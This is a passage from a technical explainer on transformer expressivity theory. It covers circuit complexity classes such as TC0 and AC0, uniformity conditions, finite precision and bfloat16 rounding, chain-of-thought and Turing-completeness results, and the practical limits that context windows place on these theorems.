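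London and Kanade give Llama as an example of models growing with their inputs. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta doubled the vector width of its largest model and raised the context window from 4,096 to 128,000 tokens. But the longer window explains little of the extra width, because labels for 128,000 positions need 17 bits, only 5 more than labels for 4,096. It seems more likely that Meta wanted a more capable model and a longer window at the same time.

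These examples are about changes from one model to the next. After training, Llama 3 uses one set of weights on every input from a single token up to its limit, so a theorem that uses new weights for each n isn't about Llama 3. At most, it could be about the sequence of models Meta might train if it kept training new ones forever. The finiteness objection from the previous section applies here too, since we couldn't determine from any finite part of that sequence whether it was L-uniform.

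Composing a list of permutations of any length requires length generalisation, or correct behaviour on inputs longer than those seen in training. Li and colleagues concede that this looks impossible for some non-uniform models. A GPT-style model with a learned position table can't learn the vector for a position that never occurs in its training data, although it could still generalise if it found a method that didn't use those vectors. Their experiments don't test length generalisation, because they trained a transformer from scratch for each task and sequence length. The large improvements they found from chain of thought are therefore evidence about what a network can learn at one length.

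*The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of methods for writing algorithms directly into a transformer's weights, proposes rules closer to how people use models. Position vectors and precision may depend on the actual input length n. The number and values of the parameters may depend on a maximum length N, but then one network has to work on every input of up to N tokens. Under these rules, anyone who uses either kind of dependence should also state how hard the length-dependent values are to compute. The paper suggests, as an example of a reasonable limit, that the weights and position vectors for lengths up to N be computable in time polynomial in log N.

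The requirement to handle every length up to N is an improvement. A deployed model with a window of 131,072 tokens has to answer short questions too, while the network that Li and colleagues build for length 131,072 doesn't have to. But the Cookbook counts position vectors separately from parameters, whereas Li and colleagues count the position table among the trainable weights. Their construction puts nearly everything specific to the task in that table. A reader who checked only the attention and feed-forward weights would find that they barely change with n, and would miss the whole circuit stored in the position table.

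### What a uniformity condition costs

London and Kanade use a similar construction for padded transformers, which they call transformers with pause tokens. Here the network has to evaluate the whole circuit in one forward pass. It gets one blank token for each gate and one for each wire, and the position vectors encode how the gates and wires connect. Two transformer layers evaluate each layer of the circuit. The first copies the current values to the wire tokens, and the second combines them at the gate tokens. The circuit has constant depth, so the number of transformer layers is also constant.

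With a polynomial number of blank tokens and vectors of length proportional to log n, these transformers match AC0 at fixed precision and TC0 at log precision. Both results hold when the transformer and circuit families are both non-uniform, and when both are L-uniform. In the L-uniform case, the position table can still hold a circuit, but a program that uses only logarithmic memory must be able to write it out.

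Whether the family is uniform matters more when London and Kanade try to prove that padding helps. For non-uniform families at fixed precision, padded transformers are strictly more powerful than unpadded ones. Circuits of size about n^k, for some fixed k, can simulate the unpadded networks, but non-uniform AC0 contains functions that need larger circuits.

Nobody has proved the corresponding fact about circuit size for uniform AC0, so the same argument fails for L-uniform families. London and Kanade prove a weaker result for these families, which compares networks of the same fixed depth and allows 2^((log n)^c) blank tokens, more than any polynomial. The result is weaker because the known lower bounds for circuits depend on being able to choose an unrelated circuit for each length, so it isn't evidence that padding helps less when the networks have to be related.

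### Where one set of weights is enough

*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* compares these definitions systematically for transformers with polynomial padding, varying the attention, width, precision, depth and uniformity. Some of the networks in the table below run the same layers about (log n)^d times, for some d of at least 1. ACᵈ and TCᵈ are like AC0 and TC0, except that the circuits may have depth proportional to (log n)^d.

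| How often the layers run | Precision | One set of weights, averaging attention | L-uniform family, averaging or softmax attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| a constant number of times | fixed | no exact class known | L-uniform AC0 |
| a constant number of times | log n or polynomial | DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 | L-uniform TC0 |
| about (log n)^d times | fixed | no exact class known | DLOGTIME-uniform ACᵈ |
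| about (log n)^d times | log n or polynomial | DLOGTIME-uniform TCᵈ | DLOGTIME-uniform TCᵈ |

The known results for one set of weights come from a 2025 paper by Merrill and Sabharwal on padded transformers. At constant depth and growing precision, the class is DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 for one set of weights and L-uniform TC0 for an L-uniform family. The L-uniform class contains the other because DLOGTIME-uniformity is the stricter condition, but nobody has proved that the L-uniform class is larger. The two would be the same if DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 equaled L.

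The difference disappears when the layers run about log n times or more. Even under the stricter DLOGTIME condition, circuits of that depth can do anything that a machine with logarithmic memory can do, so they can do the work the machine did in preparing the weights. The paper calls this "uniformity collapse". It means that when precision grows with n, one set of weights is as powerful as an L-uniform family.

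In the L-uniform column, width and attention type don't change the class, provided the network has enough bits to label its positions. Precision beyond log n doesn't change it either. At constant depth, going from fixed to growing precision raises the class from AC0 to TC0, and no polynomial increase in width can do the same.

The entries with no known class are those for fixed precision and one set of weights, the combination that most resembles a trained model running on longer and longer inputs. Fixed weights mean fixed width, so the volume stays constant and the network eventually can't give each position its own label. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* cites a result that the unpadded version decides exactly the languages definable in a limited fragment of two-variable first-order logic. It is unknown whether padding increases this power.

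Fixed-precision families also benefit from their position vectors. In the constructions that run the layers repeatedly, these vectors contain quotients and remainders computed from the position number. A fixed-precision network of constant depth can't compute these, but a machine with logarithmic memory can compute them in advance. It is an open question how much of a family's power comes from such precomputed information and how much from the layers, and the answer would be useful for a trained model with a simple position scheme.

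### Can fixed softmax attention focus on one position?

In the table, all the exact results for one set of weights use averaging attention, while real models use softmax. Softmax gives every position some attention weight, and on a long input the small weights add up. Suppose one position scores 1 higher than all the others, which are tied. For n positions, softmax with τ = 1 gives that position a weight of e/(e + n − 1), which is 23% at 10 positions but only 0.3% at 1,000. Lowering τ to 0.1 raises the weight at 1,000 positions to 96%, but at a million positions it is back down to 2%. Averaging attention would give the position a weight of 1 at every length.

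An L-uniform family can avoid this by lowering the temperature τ as n grows. At log precision, two different scores differ by at least 1/n^c for some constant c. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* shows that if 1/τ grows like a slightly larger power of n, the leftover weight on the wrong positions becomes so small that rounding removes it. The softmax network then produces exactly the same numbers as the averaging network at every layer on every input. A machine with logarithmic memory can compute a suitable τ, so the new family is L-uniform too.

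If the weights have to be the same for every n, the temperature does too, and this proof no longer works. The paper leaves open whether fully uniform softmax transformers can simulate averaging attention, but says that "some degree of non-uniformity seems necessary". That suspicion is reasonable, but nobody has proved it.

According to Barcelo and colleagues, Chiang's tutorial explains why so many constructions need a trick of this kind. Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that changing one symbol in an input of length n changes a softmax transformer's output by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. His proof assumes that the position vectors stay within a fixed bound and that no feed-forward step can magnify a small difference by more than a fixed factor. If the outputs for "yes" and "no" must also be a minimum distance apart, such a network can solve only trivial problems.

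Many constructions get around Hahn's theorem by dropping one of its conditions. One way is to lower the temperature as the input length n grows, but some others, such as letting the position vectors grow, work with fixed weights. So Hahn's theorem doesn't settle whether fully uniform softmax attention is weaker than averaging attention.

### For each n, or for all n?

A reader who wants to apply one of these theorems to a trained model can first check whether the theorem has the form "for each input length n there is a network" or "there is a network for all n".

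| Result | Form | What may change with n |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: chain of thought can evaluate any polynomial-size circuit | for each n | width, weights, position table |
| London and Kanade: padded transformers match AC0 or TC0 | for each n, in some versions with a program that writes the networks | width, weights, position vectors, padding, and precision for TC0 |
| *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*: softmax can reproduce averaging attention | for each n, with a program that writes the networks | the same, and the temperature |
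| Merrill and Sabharwal: padded averaging transformers match DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 | for all n | precision, padding |

If a theorem about what transformers can do is stated "for each n", it guarantees a suitable network for inputs of 1,000 tokens and a possibly different one for inputs of 2,000, but leaves open whether a single network could handle both. A "for all n" theorem guarantees that one set of weights works at every length, but training may not find those weights.

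A theorem about what transformers can't do is stronger if it allows different weights for each input length n. Using one network at every length is a special case of choosing a network for each length, so if no non-uniform family can do a task, no single network can either. Li and colleagues prove, for example, that constant-depth transformers with fixed precision and no chain of thought can only solve problems in AC0, even if their weights change with n and their width grows polynomially. PARITY is outside AC0, so no single network of this kind can compute the parity of bit strings of every length in one forward pass.

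## What do the theorems imply for one set of weights as inputs grow?

We can ask which complexity class a trained network belongs to only after specifying how it handles inputs of every length. The weights stay the same. The position vectors have to come from a rule that covers every position, such as a formula built from sine waves, so a learned table with 4,096 rows won't work. We also have to specify the arithmetic, including how the network rounds. Every string then gets a yes or a no, and the strings that get a yes form one language, which either is or isn't in TC0.

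In their survey, Kolaitis and Sengupta don't count input length among a transformer's parameters, because a transformer, like a finite automaton, can take strings of any length. They call this a useful abstraction and note that real context windows have a large but fixed maximum size.

### What follows when a task is outside the class

If a network's language is in uniform TC0 but the task it is meant to do is not, the network must make mistakes at infinitely many input lengths. If it made mistakes at only finitely many lengths, extra gates could correct them all, and the task would be in uniform TC0 too.

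For each mistaken string, the patch has one AND gate that outputs 1 only on that string. An OR gate combines their outputs, and a few more gates flip the original answer whenever the OR gate outputs 1. For 40 mistakes, the depth grows by a constant, and the program that writes out the circuits only needs to store 40 extra strings.

If the network made at most n³ mistakes at each length n, a patch to correct them would need at most n³ AND gates, which is still polynomial. The program might no longer be able to list the mistaken strings, so the patched circuits might form a non-uniform family. If a task is outside even non-uniform TC0, then for every k the network makes more than n^k mistakes at infinitely many lengths. These mistakes can still be a tiny fraction of the inputs, since a billion mistakes at length 1,000 would affect fewer than one string in 10^290.

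These results don't constrain the network's answers within its context window. We could reverse its answer on every input that fits in the window, and its language would stay in the same classes, because only finitely many answers would change. So even if a problem lies outside the network's class, the network could be right on every input within its window or wrong on all of them. To locate its first mistake, we need details of the particular network, such as its arithmetic or position vectors.

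### Precision that grows with the input

The strongest TC0 bounds for one set of softmax weights, those of Merrill and Sabharwal and of Chiang, let precision grow with the input. If a network stores each value in 2·log₂ n bits, it has about 20 bits per value at 1,000 tokens and about 40 at a million. The weights stay the same, but the arithmetic becomes more precise. This allows much less than new weights for every length would, since a few extra bits of precision can't encode a circuit. Still, a deployed model's precision doesn't grow with its input.

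Kolaitis and Sengupta give another reason why theorists like log precision, besides the problem of equal attention weights rounding to zero. Fixed precision lowers the class to AC0, which makes the class less informative for comparing kinds of transformer. That is a good reason for theorists to prefer log precision, but it doesn't mean that log precision describes real hardware.

Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits. It can store every whole number up to 256, but between 256 and 512 it can store only the even ones. The sum 256 + 1 lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties rounds it to 256. A running total that goes up by 1 each time therefore stops increasing at 256.

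An attention head can find the fraction of 1s in 1,000 bits by weighting every position equally, but it gets the wrong answer if it does every addition in bfloat16. The softmax denominator should be 1,000 but stops at 256, so each position gets a weight of 1/256. The weighted sum then goes up by 1/256 for each 1 in the input, and it stops at 1 for the same reason the denominator stopped at 256. An input with 300 ones and an input with 700 ones therefore produce the same output, so the output doesn't show which symbol is in the majority.

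Hardware usually avoids this by adding in a wider format. A 32-bit floating-point accumulator has 24 significant bits, so a total that goes up by 1 at a time stops growing at 2^24, or 16,777,216. That is 128 times the length of a 131,072-token window, but a network that has to handle every length would still reach it.

A wide accumulator doesn't always help, because the result is often rounded back to 16 bits. With 1,001 input bits, the fraction of 1s is about 0.5005 if there are 501 ones and about 0.4995 if there are 500, and bfloat16 rounds both to 0.5. Different weights would avoid this problem by making each 1 contribute +1 and each 0 contribute −1. The two averages would then be about +0.001 and −0.001, which bfloat16 can tell apart because its values are closer together near zero. So where a network starts to fail depends on which quantities its weights compute as well as on the number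 format.

### What fixed precision rules out

Theorists have several results for precision that never grows, and these results differ mainly in how they treat sums and positions.

Li and colleagues round after every addition, as real computers do, which makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. They object that earlier TC0 proofs compute a sum of many numbers exactly and round only at the end. With their rule, they recover the TC0 bound for log-precision numbers without exponents, but leave open whether it holds for floating-point numbers. If both the significant digits and the exponent have a fixed number of bits, they get the AC0 bound mentioned in the previous section.

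The proof treats a running sum as a finite automaton. Its states are the numbers that the format can represent, and each new term y moves it from state x to the rounded value of x + y. Tracking whether a count is odd or even would require a sequence of terms that swaps two states. But rounded addition preserves order. If a is less than b, adding the same terms to both can't make a's total larger than b's, so no sequence can swap two states or move them through a longer cycle. If the same sequence of terms repeats, the total after each repetition eventually stops changing, as a running sum of 1s does at 256 in bfloat16. Automata with no such cycles are called counter-free, and classical results give AC0 circuits for them.

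This bound excludes PARITY. Results from the 1980s, notably Johan Håstad's, further show that on long enough inputs any AC0 family agrees with PARITY on barely more than half of all strings. A network covered by the bound would therefore do hardly better than guessing on long random inputs, although the theorem doesn't specify how long they would have to be for a given model. The proof of the bound also assumes that the terms of a sum are added one after another. Parallel hardware often adds them in groups, a case that Li and colleagues leave for future work.

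Chiang, Cholak and Pillay (2023), in *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders*, also study fixed precision, but they assume the network computes each average exactly and then rounds it. Their transformers are encoders, in which every position attends to every other, and their position vectors consist of sine waves that repeat after a fixed number of positions. They prove that any language such a network decides is definable in the logic FOC[+;MOD].

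A sentence of this logic can refer to the symbol at a position and to the remainder when the position's number is divided by some fixed m. It can also count the positions with a given property, and add and compare counts. For example, it can define the strings with twice as many 1s as 0s. It cannot express that one position comes before another.

For this reason it can't define the language 0ⁿ1ⁿ, some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. Let M be a number of positions after which all the remainders in a sentence repeat. Take M 0s followed by M 1s, and swap the symbols at positions 1 and M + 1. If M is 4, this turns 00001111 into 10000111. The two positions have the same remainders, so every count stays the same, and the sentence is either true of both strings or false of both, even though only the first is in the language.

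The same argument applies directly to a network whose position vectors repeat every M positions. The network gives these two strings the same answer, so it makes a mistake by length 2M. It is unusual to get an explicit length, but this one may not be useful, because M has to be a multiple of the period of every wave. Periods of 7, 11 and 13 would give M = 1,001 and a mistake by length 2,002, but with dozens of waves M could easily exceed any context window. The argument works because the positions repeat and nothing else in the network depends on order, so precision has little to do with it. It doesn't carry over to a language model in which each position attends only to itself and earlier ones, because a head could then check for a 1 before a 0.

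Exact averaging makes this model more powerful than the one with rounded sums. If each 1 contributes the smallest positive number the format can store and each 0 contributes zero, the exact average is more than half of that number precisely when the 1s are in the majority. Rounding then turns the average into either that number or zero, so the network can decide MAJORITY at every length with values of fixed size. MAJORITY is outside AC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta, citing both papers, list AC0 as the bound for softmax and averaging encoders with fixed precision, but that bound fails if averages are exact.

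Real hardware is somewhere between the model with rounded sums and the model with exact averages. A 32-bit accumulator rounds after each addition, so the rounded model is the better description if inputs grow without bound. Within a window of 131,072 tokens, however, most of the accumulator's sums are close to exact, so the exact model may be the better guide.

A third result gives an exact match instead of an upper bound. Li and Cotterell (2026), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, build on their 2025 proof that fixed-precision transformers correspond to a fragment of temporal logic, which describes strings by the order in which things occur. The fragment's only temporal operator is "past", which states that something was true at some earlier position. In their definition, each position attends only to earlier ones, there are no position vectors, and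 the network gives its answer at an end marker.

One can use "past" to express that the first token is an a, by stating that there was an a with nothing before it. One can't use it to express that the last token is an a, or that an a was immediately followed by a b. The operator can refer to some earlier position but can't pick out the one just before. So no fixed-precision network of this kind can correctly decide, for strings of every length, whether the string ends in a, even though the task looks trivial.

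Many models include local attention, in which a head attends only to a fixed number of preceding tokens. Li and Cotterell prove that local attention adds a second operator, "at the previous position", and so enlarges the class. A network with both kinds of attention can decide whether a string ends in a. It can also check brackets that are never nested, but not brackets nested up to two deep. The theorem doesn't cover the position schemes in most deployed models, but Li and Cotterell tested two popular ones, sinusoidal and rotary, in small trained networks and found that neither made up for the lack of local attention.

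| Result | Positions and attention | What it proves | Example of an excluded language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | repeating position vectors; every position attends to all | contained in FOC[+;MOD] | 0ⁿ1ⁿ |
| Li and colleagues | any position vectors, even new ones for each length; no attention to later positions | contained in AC0 | PARITY |
| Li and Cotterell | no position vectors; attention only to earlier positions | equal to temporal logic with "past" alone | strings that end in a |

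### A correct network for PARITY

Fixed-precision networks with rounded sums can't decide PARITY at every length, but one set of weights can if the arithmetic is exact. David Chiang and Peter Cholak built such a network with two layers in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022). The input has N tokens, a start marker at position 0 followed by the bits, and the vector for position i contains i/N and (−1)^i.

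Let k be the number of 1s. In the first layer, a head that attends equally to all positions computes k/N. The feed-forward network then looks for the position whose number is k. With x = k/N − i/N, it can do this by computing

relu(x + 1/N) − 2·relu(x) + relu(x − 1/N),

which is 1/N at position k and 0 at every other position. The remaining question is whether position k is even or odd. The second layer has two heads, one that gives more weight to even positions and one that gives more to odd positions. Each takes a weighted average of the values from the previous step, nearly all of which are zero. If k is even, the first head gets the larger result, and if k is odd, the second does. The sign of the difference is the answer.

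The difference has the right sign at every length, but it becomes very small as inputs grow. The value at position k is 1/N, and averaging over N positions divides it by roughly N again. If there are equally many even and odd positions and the attention scores are +1 and −1, the difference is about 1.52/N². That is 0.00015 for 100 tokens, 0.0000015 for 1,000 and about 9 × 10^−11 for 131,072. If the network converts this number into a probability in the usual way, the right answer gets a probability of about 0.5000004 at 1,000 tokens.

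Hahn's theorem from the previous section explains why some shrinkage is unavoidable. Changing one bit always reverses the parity but, under his conditions, barely changes the output on a long input, so the outputs for "odd" and "even" have to move closer together as the input grows. The construction is consistent with this theorem because its output only has to be on the correct side of zero.

This network therefore computes PARITY at every length if the arithmetic is exact and only the sign of the output has to be right, but it fails beyond a certain length if the output must exceed a fixed margin. Chiang and Cholak show that layer normalisation can restore the margin by rescaling the vectors. But rescaling cannot recover a difference that earlier rounding has erased.

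In bfloat16 the difference would be lost early, because the format has only 128 values from one half up to 1. Once N exceeds 256, some neighbouring values of k/N must round to the same number. The first layer then can't distinguish a count of k from a count of k + 1, and one of the two answers must be wrong. With 32-bit values, this collision becomes unavoidable only when N exceeds 16,777,216. Rounding errors could cause wrong answers much sooner, because the values that should be exactly zero may be slightly off, and the second layer adds up all N of them.

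### Which functions can one transformer approximate at every length?

PARITY requires an exact answer, but another question is when a single network can keep its error small at all lengths. Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré (2026) answer this for a special kind of input in *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths*. Their sequences are samples of a signal over a fixed period, such as one day's temperatures, and a longer sequence samples the same period more often. The signal has to be continuous in a uniform sense, so the values of neighbouring samples get closer as the number of samples grows. The transformer also receives the position i/n, which in the temperature example is the time as a fraction of the day.

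The task is a family of functions, one for each length n. Each function must be continuous, and its output at a position can depend only on the samples up to that position. The theorem is that one transformer can approximate the whole family, to any chosen accuracy, exactly when the functions converge to a single continuous function of the underlying signal as n grows. The weights may depend on the accuracy but not on n. One attention layer and one feed-forward network are enough, and no deeper transformer can approximate a family that fails the condition.

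A running total divided by n meets the condition, because with finer samples it approaches an integral. The function that outputs (−1)^n at every position doesn't, because it keeps alternating between 1 and −1 however finely we sample, so it has no limit. A fixed transformer fails on this function even when the signal is constant, because its outputs at lengths n and n + 1 get arbitrarily close as n grows, while the correct answers stay 2 apart. For large n, its error at one of the two lengths must therefore be at least about 1, and a network that always outputs 0 has an error of 1 at every length.

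This failure depends on the position vectors. If the vector at every position also contained (−1)^n, a network could copy it to the output. Furuya and colleagues prove a similar limit: a transformer can't even output i/n if position affects only the attention scores and there is no special start token. On a constant signal, all the values it averages are the same, so every position gets the same output whatever the attention weights are. The error in outputting i/n then reaches at least 1/2 as n grows.

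The theorem assumes real-number arithmetic, and it may also require a very large network. For functions that meet an extra smoothness condition, the paper bounds the error in terms of the number of parameters p. For one-dimensional signals and the simplest smoothness condition, the bound is a constant times the cube root of (log log p)/(log p). Going from a million parameters to a trillion lowers that cube root only from about 0.57 to 0.49. This is an upper bound, so a better construction might need far fewer parameters, but the bound guarantees little accuracy for a network of practical size.

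The theorem also probably doesn't apply to language. Adding words to a document doesn't sample the same signal more finely, and consecutive words can have very different vectors however long the document is. Furuya and colleagues measured how quickly the largest jump between two tokens shrinks as the tokens get closer together, using an exponent that is 0 if the jump doesn't shrink at all. The exponent averaged about 0.34 for features that a pretrained time-series model computed from weather data, and was between 0.011 and 0.013 for a language model's input vectors on seven sources of text.

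## What changes when the same weights run for many steps?

Most of the results so far concern a single forward pass. A model that writes a chain of thought runs the same weights once per token, which changes the finiteness objection.

A Turing machine has a finite table of rules, a read head and a tape of cells. At each step it finds the rule for its current state and the symbol under the head, then writes a symbol, moves by one cell and enters a new state. The table may have only a few dozen rows, but the machine can still compute a function on infinitely many inputs, because its tape can be as long as the computation requires. In a chain of thought, the weights act as the rule table, which theorists call the finite control, and the tokens act as the tape, so one finite set of weights can produce behaviour at every input length.

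Researchers have shown this with commercial models, using an old model of computation called a Lag system, which operates on a string of symbols. At each step it reads the first few symbols, appends one or more to the end according to a rule, and deletes the first. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, constructed a Lag system that reads two symbols at a time and simulates a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. They found a prompt with which Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 correctly applied all 2,027 of the system's rules. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, did the same with Meta's Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct and a system of 1,857 rules.

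The model's part in this is a finite function with 1,857 cases, all of which can be checked. Because no rule depends on more than two symbols, those cases determine what the system does with strings of any length, so nobody has to choose how to extend the function to longer inputs. However, the string is outside the model. A simple loop takes symbols from the front of the string, gives them to the model and adds the model's output to the end. A chatbot instead continues from its most recent tokens.

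Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that inherent computational limits can't explain language models' reported failures at reasoning and planning. That conclusion seems too strong, because the result assumes unlimited steps and unlimited outside memory, and the models that failed had neither. Untrained networks with random weights also passed the test, once the researchers had trained an encoder and a decoder to translate the symbols. A lookup table with 1,857 rows would pass too, so we can learn little about how good a model is from the fact that it passes.

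### How much does a longer chain add?

An ordinary transformer attends to all earlier tokens, so checking two-symbol cases can't show what it does at every length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) instead classifies transformers by how many tokens they write before answering an input of length n.

A chain whose length grows only as log n leaves the transformer in TC0. With two possible tokens and a chain of log₂ n of them, there are n possible chains. A circuit can test all of them in parallel, checking that each token is the one the transformer would write after the tokens before it. Exactly one chain passes, and its last token is the answer. Each check is a single forward pass, so the depth stays constant. A larger vocabulary gives more chains, but still only polynomially many. Merrill and Sabharwal prove only the weaker upper bound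 of L, and suggest that such transformers might solve L-complete problems. The counting argument rules this out unless TC0 = L.

A transformer that writes about n intermediate tokens for an input of length n can decide any regular language. For example, it can track five objects through a series of swaps by writing down the current arrangement, one of 120 possible, after each swap. Each forward pass only has to find the next swap in the input and apply it to the last arrangement. Without the written tokens, no transformer in TC0 can track the objects at every input length unless TC0 = NC1.

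With polynomially many tokens, transformers with fixed weights decide exactly the languages in P. They can't decide any others, because an ordinary computer can run polynomially many forward passes in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal show that they can decide every language in P by simulating a Turing machine at one token per step.

Each token records the new state, the symbols written and the direction of each move. The network never stores the whole tape. It finds the read head's position by averaging all the moves so far, then uses attention to look up the most recent step at which the machine was on the same cell. The symbol written at that step is the one now under the read head.

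Averages make this lookup awkward, because cell 3 appears as 3/10 at position 10 and as 3/20 at position 20. The network solves this with layer normalisation. It takes the cell's average x and y = 1/i, where i is the position, forms the vector (x, y, −x, −y) and rescales it to length 1. The result depends only on the ratio x/y, which is 3 at both positions. For cells q and k, the dot product of the two vectors is

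(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1)),

which equals 1 only when q = k.

The construction assumes averaging attention in which each position can attend only to strictly earlier ones. It also needs layer normalisation to act on selected parts of a vector, whereas standard models normalise the whole thing. Precision grows in proportion to log(n + t), where n is the input length and t is the number of tokens written. The network needs no position vectors and uses the same weights for every n, so it can't reach P/poly, unlike the non-uniform families of Li and colleagues.

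The growing precision already matters at cell 64. The score for comparing cell 64 with cell 65 is about 0.00000003 below 1, and a 32-bit format rounds it to 1, so attention can no longer distinguish the two cells. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) also warn, in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, that rounding to 32 bits can break such constructions at short context lengths.

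Most of the separations above depend on conjectures such as TC0 ≠ NC1. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) prove without any such conjecture that some problems are solvable with n^1.01 tokens but not with any constant multiple of n. The same gap exists between any well-behaved step count r(n) of at least n and any slightly larger power of r(n). Known simulations between transformers and Turing machines already separate r steps from r^9 steps. Le and colleagues pad inputs with blank tokens to show that if one small increase in the exponent made no new problems solvable, the next small increase wouldn't either. Repeating this up to r^9 would contradict the known separation. In their construction, the weights are fixed, but the position vectors contain numbers computed from the input length.

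### Turing-complete with a fixed number of bits

A type of transformer is Turing-complete if, for every Turing machine, some transformer of that type can simulate it. In earlier proofs, either the precision or the width had to grow with the input. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) keeps both fixed and lets only the context window grow. The window slides, so the model can write any number of tokens, but each new token depends only on the last s tokens, where s is the window length.

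The network uses its window as a queue, in which every token holds a tape symbol and a state. The network has one layer and one attention head, and it combines the symbol in the oldest token with the state in the newest to work out the next token. The oldest token then drops out of the window. The tape's contents circulate, and the simulated machine returns to any given cell after about s tokens.

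Fixed precision is enough here because the network only has to identify the newest and oldest tokens in the window, not label every position separately. A token's position vector depends on its distance from the newest token. One entry of the vector is 1 for the newest token, 2 for the oldest (at distance s − 1), and 0 for all others. Handling a longer tape requires changing s but none of the weights.

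Li and Wang prove that transformers of constant size with a window proportional to s(n), where s(n) is at least n, decide exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to s(n). With a polynomial window, this class is PSPACE. The simulation can be slow, because each machine step can take about s(n) tokens. A computation that uses 1,000 memory cells for a million steps could therefore need about a billion tokens. Their *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025) reduces this to about s(n)^c tokens per step, where c can be as small as one likes if the network has enough layers and heads. With c = 0.1, each step in the example would take about 2 tokens instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

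These proofs still use averaging attention. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) uses softmax attention, which can't easily pick out one cell on a long tape but is good at counting. Its proof therefore has the transformer simulate a counter machine, which is also Turing-complete. A counter machine stores a few whole numbers, adds to or subtracts from them, and tests whether they are zero.

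Suppose the model must decide whether a string contains an even number of a's. It keeps writing a token that means "subtract 2" while the number of a's minus twice the number of these tokens is above zero. For six a's, it writes three of these tokens, reaches zero and accepts the string. For five, it reaches −1, where no rule applies, and rejects the string. The order of the tokens doesn't matter, so the model needs no position vectors.

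Counting alone can't recognise palindromes, however long the chain, because it ignores too much of the order of the letters. Jiang and colleagues add a position scheme, the same for every machine, that lets the network compare the input with the binary digits of the current length. The model writes filler tokens until those digits show where the first letter of the alphabet occurs in the input, then repeats this for every other letter. The counter machine can then read the input as a set of numbers. For an input of 16 letters, the first of these numbers is at least 2^17, so the filler alone would fill a window of 131,072 tokens before the computation started.

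Brösamle and Eckstein build a separate softmax network for each limit T on the number of machine steps, rather than one network for all lengths. Each network works on every input within its limit. Its depth and width grow as log T, so they roughly double when T is squared. Its position vectors are binary numerals, and they estimate that 16-bit bfloat16 values are enough for contexts of up to about 10^38 tokens. This is closer to how companies build models, because developers also choose a maximum length before fixing the weights.

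| Construction | Attention | What must grow, besides the window | Tokens for t machine steps on s cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | averaging | precision, as log(n + t) | about t |
| Li and Wang, *Constant Bit-size* | averaging | only the distance s in the position rule | about t·s |
| Jiang and colleagues | softmax, with scores multiplied by log n | precision, in proportion to t | exponential in t |
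| Brösamle and Eckstein | softmax | depth and width, as log T | about t |

### "Not Turing-complete in practice"

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (journal version 2023), Merrill and Sabharwal wrote that their results suggested that "transformers are not Turing-complete in practice". They were replying to older proofs that assumed infinite precision.

Merrill and Sabharwal's conclusion still holds for a single forward pass, the only case their paper covers. Limited precision is no longer the obstacle once a model can write and reread tokens. Their separate paper on chain of thought shows that transformers with logarithmic precision can solve every problem in P, and Li and Wang show that transformers with constant precision can simulate any Turing machine.

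The words "in practice" are still justified, but now because all these constructions need a window that grows without limit. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that one fixed transformer can compute different functions when only its prompt changes. It also identifies the bounded windows of real models as a limitation of research on Turing-completeness.

### A budget of 131,072 tokens

In most deployed models the input and the output share the window, and generation stops when it is full. A polynomial number of steps then becomes a budget. If a task needs one written token for each input token, a window of 131,072 tokens limits the input to 65,536, less one or two for a start marker and the answer. More demanding tasks run out much sooner:

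| Tokens written for an input of n tokens | Largest input, window of 131,072 | Largest input, window of 262,144 |
|---|---|---|
| n | 65,536 | 131,072 |
| n·log₂ n | about 9,200 | about 17,400 |
| n² | 361 | 511 |
| n³ | 50 | 63 |
| 2^n | 16 | 17 |

Merrill and Sabharwal's method for deciding whether one point in a directed graph can be reached from another takes on the order of n² tokens, where n is the length of the graph's description in tokens. The description could be up to 361 tokens long if the method took exactly n² tokens, but only 114 if it took 10n². Both counts are quadratic, so the theorem applies equally to both.

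These limits assume that the model writes one token per swap, which the theorems don't require when it tracks five objects. A network that could combine eight swaps in each forward pass would need to write only n/8 tokens, and its longest input would rise from 65,536 swaps to about 116,500. To prove from the token budget that the network can't handle longer inputs, we would need to know the most it can do in one pass.

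With a sliding window, a model can run for any number of steps, but its memory is still limited to what the window holds, about 279 kilobytes. A logical formula with 300 variables and a trial assignment of true or false to each would easily fit. The model could in principle search for an assignment that makes the formula true, but trying all of them would take more than 10^90 tokens.

The model can also save memory by writing a summary and starting again from the summary alone. Brösamle and Eckstein prove that a context window proportional to the machine's memory is then enough, while the total number of tokens stays proportional to the machine's running time.

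### A finite automaton or a computer with a short tape?

Both descriptions are correct for a model with a bounded window, as they are for a laptop. If the window slides and the model always picks its most likely token, the model is a finite automaton with up to 2^2,228,224 states, one for each way to fill the window. As with the laptop, this description predicts little. We can't use it to work out what would happen with a longer window, because the automaton for a window of 262,144 tokens need not resemble the one for 131,072.

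If the model is instead a universal machine with a short tape, the table above gives predictions that a person could test without looking inside the network. Doubling the window should double the longest input the model can handle with a linear method, raise it by about 40% with a quadratic one, and add a single token with an exponential one. Failures should begin when the working no longer fits in the window, and letting the model summarise or use outside memory should postpone them.

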